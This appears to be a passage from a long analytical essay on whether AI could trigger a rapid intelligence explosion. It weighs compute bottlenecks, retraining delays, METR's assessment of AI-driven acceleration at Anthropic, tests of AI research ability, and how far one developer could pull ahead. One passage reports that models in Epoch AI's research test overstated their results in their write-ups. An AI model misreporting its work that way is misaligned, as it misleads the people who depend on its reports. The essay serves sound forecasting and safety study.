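| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | No maximum |

Estimates from the rest of the economy imply that progress could speed up by a factor of at most about 2 to 100. Epoch AI cites a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace.

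The equal weights in the table are a generous assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, the maximum speed-up at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

The elasticity also changes the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the condition for each case. In the notation of the growth model, λ accounts for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find:

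- **Elasticity above 1:** λ must be greater than β, as in the simple model.
- **Elasticity of exactly 1:** λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must be greater than β.
- **Elasticity below 1:** β must be below zero, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough for an explosion. The middle case is also demanding. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, self-improvement sustains itself in the simple model, but if labour has only half the weight, the effective value of λ falls to 0.3 and progress dies away.

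### Experiments need chips

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Then they looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

Companies had moved heavily towards compute, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58. If that estimate is right, the two are substitutes, and a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

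But the largest models had grown enormously over the same years. If researchers need to test ideas on models close to the largest size, each useful experiment now takes far more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted experiments at the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

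The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of the compute used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

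The assumption weakens the second version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes. Once the calculation holds training compute constant, only staff numbers can vary, so the estimate provides very little evidence about experiments. The first version is more robust, but its estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated compute prices. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

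Forethought argues that chips would limit AI research less than the figures from manufacturing suggest. Those figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The figures also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and fast-thinking AI might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

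The manufacturing figures also measure the effect of hiring more workers, while an explosion would produce smarter workers as well. In a survey cited by Forethought, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in the field were as good as the top employee instead of the median one.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an AI model needs half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. This does not help if the experiments have to be close to the size of the largest models, but Forethought doubts that they have to be. Over the past decade, algorithms kept improving even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which sharply reduced the number of near-full-size experiments anyone could run.

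That is good evidence against an elasticity close to zero, but weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same decade and the extra researchers could have made up for the missing experiments.

Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because it judges a maximum speed-up below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. Someone who finds a tenfold limit perfectly plausible has no reason to accept that range. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that AI's effective training compute could grow at least a hundred-thousandfold in under a year without more hardware.

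Even strong advocates of a fast takeoff expect the limited supply of chips to slow it. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that a millionfold increase in research effort would make algorithms improve about ten times as fast, and rules out an "overnight intelligence explosion". Aschenbrenner expects the tenfold gain to come from using chips better. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. An intern described repeatedly proposing experiments whose results a senior researcher could already predict.

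Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency normally improves tenfold every two years. At ten times that pace, it would improve 100,000-fold in a year, but only about 18-fold in three months.

He also reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury: if extra research effort speeds up progress so much, why do the tens of thousands of academics working on machine learning contribute so little to the leading models? One likely answer is that academics have few chips. They also can't see the companies' unpublished methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, but it is one of the few real cases of abundant research labour with very little compute.

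A shortage of chips could also limit progress because some algorithms only help in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute.

Researchers still disagree widely about this. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives a 10–20% chance that AI will set off a large intelligence explosion on fixed compute within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of extreme superintelligence in that time above 50%.

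### Waiting for models to train

The time needed to train each new model, about three months, may also slow an explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that, in its central case, retraining makes acceleration only about 20% slower. Software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles if retraining is ignored, and six times if it is included, because developers use one doubling to make training twice as fast.

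A simulation gives a much longer delay. It begins when AI has just taken over all the research and software is improving about ten times as fast as it was in early 2025. It ends when the equations reach infinity, which stands in for whatever limit real software would hit. The table shows how many months this takes.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First training run took 100 days | First training run took 30 days |
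|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not reported |
| 1.5, with a much faster start | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The two calculations differ because the first assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while in the simulation full automation arrives when a run still takes 100 days. Forethought concludes that retraining matters more if automation is sudden. This is a particular problem for the narrow scenario, because a project that jumps from a low start has had no reason or opportunity to shorten its training runs in advance.

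The column for progress without retraining covers improvements that work on a finished model, such as better tools, better prompts and cheaper ways of running it. Forethought accepts that these could make a very fast takeoff possible if they are large enough.

### Work that needs judgement

Aschenbrenner accepts that the last 10% of a researcher's job might be especially hard to automate, and that until AI can do it, relying on people would limit the overall speed-up. His best guess is that this would delay an explosion by a couple of years. The hardest part may be judgement, or "research taste", which includes choosing what to work on and recognising which results matter.

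Economists disagree about how serious such gaps are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and innovation, describes a model by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which slowly improving tasks hold back growth even as AI automates the others. It contrasts this with a model by Davidson and others in which growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. A human share of 10% would not be a lasting limit if AI kept reducing it.

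In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says he thinks AI research depends less on judgement than people suppose. He compares it with mathematics, where an OpenAI model had recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quotes Ord as saying there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either. Persistently trying one idea after another is more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mostly want to know what makes a model better, whereas mathematicians want understanding as well as answers.

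One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work. A company has to turn a vague goal such as general intelligence into a score, and an AI may find ways to raise the score without getting closer to the goal. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The paper adds that methods invented for one narrow test often work elsewhere. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images.

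Patel says AI can do without good judgement. An AI with poor judgement can make up for it by testing many more ideas, but in AI research that takes many more chips. Checking a finished proof takes little compute, whereas checking a new training method requires training a model with it. In the narrow scenario the project can't get more chips, so AI would still need good judgement.

People also disagree about data. AI companies spend heavily on it, and a shortage could hold back new abilities. Forethought replies that better software, by definition, gets the same ability from less compute and data, so an explosion would not depend on collecting more data. Patel adds that pretraining data has improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text, and that machine learning researchers can work on both without expertise in other fields.

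### Two kinds of progress, both necessary

The simple growth model counts research labour as one total, so enough weak researchers can always match a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the strange implication that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

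Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, a group that studies AI governance, instead divided research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can do some of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, and AI can improve in two ways:

- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- **Efficiency** is how much output AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Doing a task better counts as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent result as equivalent to several adequate ones.

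Efficiency gains alone can speed up research only so much while people still have to do some of the tasks. If people do a tenth of the research, and AI and human work combine in fixed proportions, research can go at most ten times as fast, as in the 100-day project. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370 times. Progress still slows down near that limit unless AI takes over more of the tasks.

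Greater capability alone also fails to produce an intelligence explosion, because as AI learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to handle all of them and each task gets less computing power. But greater efficiency lets more AI researchers run on those chips, much as population growth supplies more human researchers.

Each kind of progress therefore has its own return to research effort. The return for efficiency is measured in doublings of the AI labour the chips can supply, and the return for capability in doublings of the limit set by the human tasks. Self-improvement sustains itself only if both returns are above one, and the lower return determines how strongly it accelerates.

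Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. The number of research staff had been increasing about 2.4-fold a year, but four sources gave very different figures for efficiency growth. The last column below shows the return each would imply by itself.

| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|
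| Compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to pretrain a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed for image recognition at a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| The part of progress in pretraining that does not depend on larger training runs | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

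The first measure has half the weight in the average because running AI researchers depends on the cost of running models rather than training them. The fourth comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold did not depend on scale. If 2.6-fold is the right figure for a world with a fixed stock of chips, self-improvement would fade almost immediately.

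No complete list of research tasks exists, so Tadepalli estimated the capability return indirectly. METR measures AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributed 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli then used 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing to estimate how much work lies beyond a given horizon. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

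With *k* for how quickly the amount of work thins out as tasks get longer, and σ for the elasticity of substitution, the formula is:

**Capability return = *k* × software's share × growth of the time horizon ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)**

The central values give a return of 3.45. But only 15 of the 96 tasks took people longer than four hours, and *k* depends on those 15. Fitting *k* to all the tasks longer than one hour lowers it from 1.31 to 0.52 and lowers the return to about 1.4.

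To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible inputs:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

A software intelligence explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against treating this figure as the probability of such an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to span the published evidence.

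The finding that efficiency has a lower return than capability is more robust, and it held in 80% of draws. Efficiency was the only obstacle in 37% of all draws, and capability in 7%. The length of the tasks AI can do has grown very quickly, but the amount of work that a given stock of chips can do has grown only slightly faster than the research effort behind it. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

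The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. It omits limits on compute for training and experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Those limits would probably make an explosion less likely than the draws suggest. For example, if experimental compute is counted as part of research effort, that effort grows faster, at about 3.2-fold a year, and the central efficiency return falls to 0.8.

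Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Some human work always remains in the model, so it can't represent fully automated research. It also treats superhuman judgement as only a gain in efficiency, although such judgement might let AI find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers would.

### How much delay is too much?

Tadepalli's definition of an explosion sets no time limit. With a return of 1.07, cumulative research effort has to double about 14 times before the pace of progress doubles. Even if progress started at ten times its historical pace, the pace would take about ten months to double. With a return of 2.21, the top of the interval for the lower return, less than one doubling of research effort is enough. Many of the explosions in the 49% are therefore far too slow for the narrow scenario.

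A shortage of chips also sets a minimum length for a takeoff. In the earlier illustration, software efficiency doubles ten times, starting from Forethought's early-2025 pace of six months per doubling. If the elasticity is 0.71, as in manufacturing, research can go at most 5.7 times as fast, so the ten doublings take almost 11 months even with unlimited AI labour. At 0.83 the minimum is about two months, which allows a takeoff lasting months but not days. Both figures assume that ideas do not get harder to find, so the real times would be longer.

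Training time alone rules out a takeoff within days, unless changes to a finished model can produce nearly all the improvement. A takeoff over a few months could still happen if training runs had already become much shorter. But that would probably be because AI was already speeding up developers' research, in which case the takeoff would not begin from a low starting point.

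## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

By late 2026, AI was substantially speeding up AI research in at least one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that most of the increase came from AI's help. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind it, but METR had what it called unprecedented access to the company's internal data.

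### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic could decline individual data requests, and METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models itself.

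Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. This headline estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released, dating them from the day most employees could use them. The score has recently risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate.

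The answer depends on how one analyses the scores:

| Analysis of the index | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other choices METR tried in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers, not just Anthropic | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, since interpreting a five-point gain requires deciding how much harder the next five points are. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the index alone can't distinguish a slight acceleration from a near tripling.

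METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals'. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If it was partly catching up, 1.4 is a better guide to how much the whole field has accelerated.

### Is AI the cause?

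AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the release in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new way of training and using models is enough to explain that acceleration without a feedback loop.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that with AI's help they now tried far more of them.

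METR concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

Outsiders can't check this guess. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

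METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence is enough to show that Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster, but anyone who accepts the 80% figure is mostly trusting METR's judgement. One reason to trust it is that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

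### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, set out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. **Software is only part of progress.** The rest comes from larger training runs. Suppose software and compute each used to supply one unit of progress a year. If compute still supplies one, software has to supply three to double the total. Cotra puts the necessary speed-up in software at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of it.
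2. **Labour is only part of software research.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. **Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.** AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that researchers need to be about ten times as fast.

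Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from giving every researcher nine colleagues, who would need coordinating.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra thinks the two figures agree surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. When Anthropic suggested a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a more precise definition. Under that definition, a fourfold gain means that the company would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them all and have its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. The post called a gain of that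 size very unlikely at the time.

Cotra's answer also depends on the elasticity. At 0.71, the manufacturing figure from the debate about compute, tripling the pace of software progress takes about 23 times as much labour, not nine times. At 0.5, no amount of labour can triple it. If AI has tripled the pace of software progress, a shortage of chips can't limit research as severely as the most pessimistic estimates imply. But someone confident in those estimates could reasonably conclude that METR's figure is too high.

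If software progress at Anthropic is 2.5 to 3 times as fast as Forethought's estimate for early 2025, software efficiency would double every two months or a little more. In the earlier illustration of the narrow scenario, with ten doublings in three months, the first doubling had to take between 12 and 34 days, depending on the returns to research effort. On these assumptions, Anthropic's pace is about two to six times too slow to begin a takeoff that short, even if progress accelerates afterwards.

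### Counting code

The companies' own figures are more dramatic than METR's. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Tom's Hardware. By August, the share of research work done with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% to 26%. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going.

Writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If it takes up a third of the working week, an AI that did all of it instantly would make the researcher only one and a half times as fast, because the other two thirds would remain. Some of the time saved would go into checking the AI's work.

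The supervision figure has a similar problem. If it measured shares of working time, and AI did 26% of the work instantly without helping with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI does help with the rest. It could be smaller if people hand over mainly routine work, or if AI does work that nobody would otherwise have done.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI coding tools became common. The company says in *When AI builds itself* that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code but not their quality.

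Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless thinks the figure is informative. Kwa (2026) put it into several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that code is as good and concise as it was before 2025. If AI writes four lines where a person would have written one, most of the eightfold increase disappears. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

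Anthropic's other figures cover narrower skills. Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of work to produce a growth spurt and then run out.

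OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. It announced in September 2026 that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company said overall progress would probably not speed up as much, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

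Its November figures varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of computing a day on coding agents.

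### Why nobody has a clean experiment

The best way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to give people a set of tasks and randomly choose which ones they may use AI for. METR did this with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025, and found that AI made them about 20% slower.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools that August. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why its results are unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. These developers probably benefit most from AI, so a trial without them will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably measure how long a task took when a developer ran several agents at once.

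The trial from early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to late 2026, and no equally rigorous study has replaced it. It is still a good reason not to assume that tools make people faster just because they are popular.

Surveys have not provided strong evidence either. Anthropic used a survey of its staff in February 2026 to support its claim that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the claim but found the survey weak evidence for it, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

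### Can AI do the research itself?

Tests of AI's research ability avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on people's impressions of their own work. The results vary greatly with how much of the problem the AI has to define for itself.

The most favourable result, on choosing experiments, comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the work for everyone, so differences in programming skill did not matter. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem.

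This matters for the shortage of chips because a project that needs less than half the compute to learn the same thing is in much the same position as one with more than twice as many chips for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That rate implies that the best model at the start of that period was about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempt. AI went from well below the experts to well above them in less than a year, and it did so steadily rather than in one leap.

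In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models the harder problem of inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are not a fair test of invention.

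*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two questions from research that had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

METR's latest tests follow the same pattern. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on 20 November, updates METR's time-horizon measurements and covers publicly available models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

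The models did worse at tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new ways of evaluating AI, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *MIT Technology Review*. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised that they struggled with open-ended work.

| Test | What the AI had to do | Result |
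|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal* | Choose and interpret experiments on a set problem | 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt |
| Epoch AI | Invent a training method to match a recent human one | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Answer two unpublished research questions | Engineering completed, but both results rejected |
| METR | Design useful new evaluations of AI | No useful designs, by *MIT Technology Review*'s account |

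The tests used different models, and at the rate Jaffe and Sherburn found, a model six months older would be only a quarter as efficient. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the models' ages. But METR, whose tests were the most recent of the four, still found a weakness in judgement, so age can't explain all of it.

A more likely explanation is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. It has produced large gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, where it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. *TasteVal* also tests judgement, but only within a problem that someone has already set.

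METR's twofold estimate has the same limitation, since it covers well-specified tasks. If AI is becoming much better at work that computers can grade and only slightly better at everything else, the index will make AI look closer to doing research alone than it is.

### Was the acceleration visible?

Naam, who estimated that the feedback loop was far too weak to sustain itself, argued in September 2026 that recent trends showed no acceleration. METR published its assessment two months later, and much of the data in it was not public when Naam was writing.

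His reading was consistent with the public data. Mowshowitz acknowledges that, based only on the models Anthropic has released, you can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and was otherwise no faster than before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, suggests that such a jump may simply have come from Anthropic using more compute than its earlier trend would predict, since Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new class of larger models. The analysis adds that, if so, later models might return to a slower pace.

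If there had been only a single jump, the scores of later models should have risen at the old rate from a higher starting point. The scores of the unreleased models have risen faster than that. Adding the newer unreleased models increased the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times, and Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a jump alone as the explanation.

A jump may still account for some of the change. A LessWrong user redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that the data also fit a jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. The post also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and may be versions of the same underlying models. If so, METR's graph has fewer independent data points than it appears to.

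Naam's claim is therefore probably wrong about Anthropic, where even the explanation that includes a jump also requires a substantial acceleration. It is closer to right for the whole field, where the increase is about 1.4 times and small changes in the analysis could shrink it further. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

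Naam may still be right that AI progress has not run away. METR's main estimate compares two rates of progress, one before October 2025 and one after. A self-sustaining loop should produce a rate that keeps rising, and a year of data is too little to show whether this rate will. Cotra would reply that because ideas get harder to find, even a constant rate requires increasing help from AI. That is a good reason to think the loop is getting stronger, but AI's growing contribution might only be enough to maintain the new rate.

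### No longer a standing start

The change was gradual enough for people to disagree about whether it had reached an agreed threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that the company meets it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automating that research is plausibly the cause.

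In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97x.

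METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

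The narrow scenario assumes that AI has not noticeably sped up research when the explosion begins. At Anthropic that is no longer true, even if the real speed-up is 1.3 times rather than two. A takeoff there would begin with AI already writing most of the code, helping to choose experiments and making researchers several times as productive. Another project could still begin from a low level, but it would have to overtake companies that already have this help.

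METR had warned Anthropic about this in the spring, when it reviewed the February risk report and objected that Anthropic's argument considered the full automation of research but overlooked the substantial acceleration that could come first. By autumn, METR thought this acceleration was happening. This also roughly matches Christiano's 2018 prediction that AI would make research steadily faster before it could do the research alone.

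A gradual speed-up could still become abrupt later. METR's account is mainly about AI helping people, though staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of model training. If people still supply the judgement, their time limits how fast the rest of the research can go. If AI learned to supply it too within a few months, that limit would disappear and progress could suddenly accelerate. The tests suggest that AI is still weakest at judgement, which is consistent with a late jump of this kind.

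METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible ones. Christiano's illustration of accelerating progress gives a rough schedule, in which research speed doubles a second time six months after the first. If the first doubling had happened at Anthropic by October 2026, the second would be due around April 2027. Research at four times the original pace by then would be the first clear sign that the acceleration was self-reinforcing, while a pace still about twice the original would be evidence against that schedule.

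An abrupt phase might also look more sudden from outside than it was. The public learns about a model when a company releases it, but Anthropic's staff, for example, may have already used it for months to build the next one. Outsiders who saw only the releases could mistake steady acceleration inside the company for a leap from a low starting point.

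## Could one developer pull far ahead of the rest?

A project can go through takeoff alone only if it finishes before any rival begins or finds a way to stop the others. Its chances therefore depend on how long its lead is compared with the takeoff. A one-week lead is enough if the takeoff lasts a few days, but not if it lasts three months.

### Three months behind

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The efficiency of the leader's software starts at 1 and doubles after twelve months, then after another six, then after another three, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before.

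| Month | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 times |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 5.3 | 3 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 6.4 | 5 times |

The follower is always three months behind, but the leader's advantage grows because more and more progress happens in three months. If the follower were only one month behind, the advantage in the last row would be about 2.3 times.

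If the pattern continued, the leader would reach infinity in month 24, but a minimum generation time would prevent this. If doubling times stopped shrinking at three quarters of a month, the leader's advantage would level off at four doublings, or a factor of 16. If the leader then reached a limit on what software can do, the follower would catch up three months later.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on test scores, the leading models have recently gained roughly two points a month, so a three-month lead amounts to about six points. If progress were ten times faster, the same lead would be about 60 points, nearly twice the 32-point gap between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

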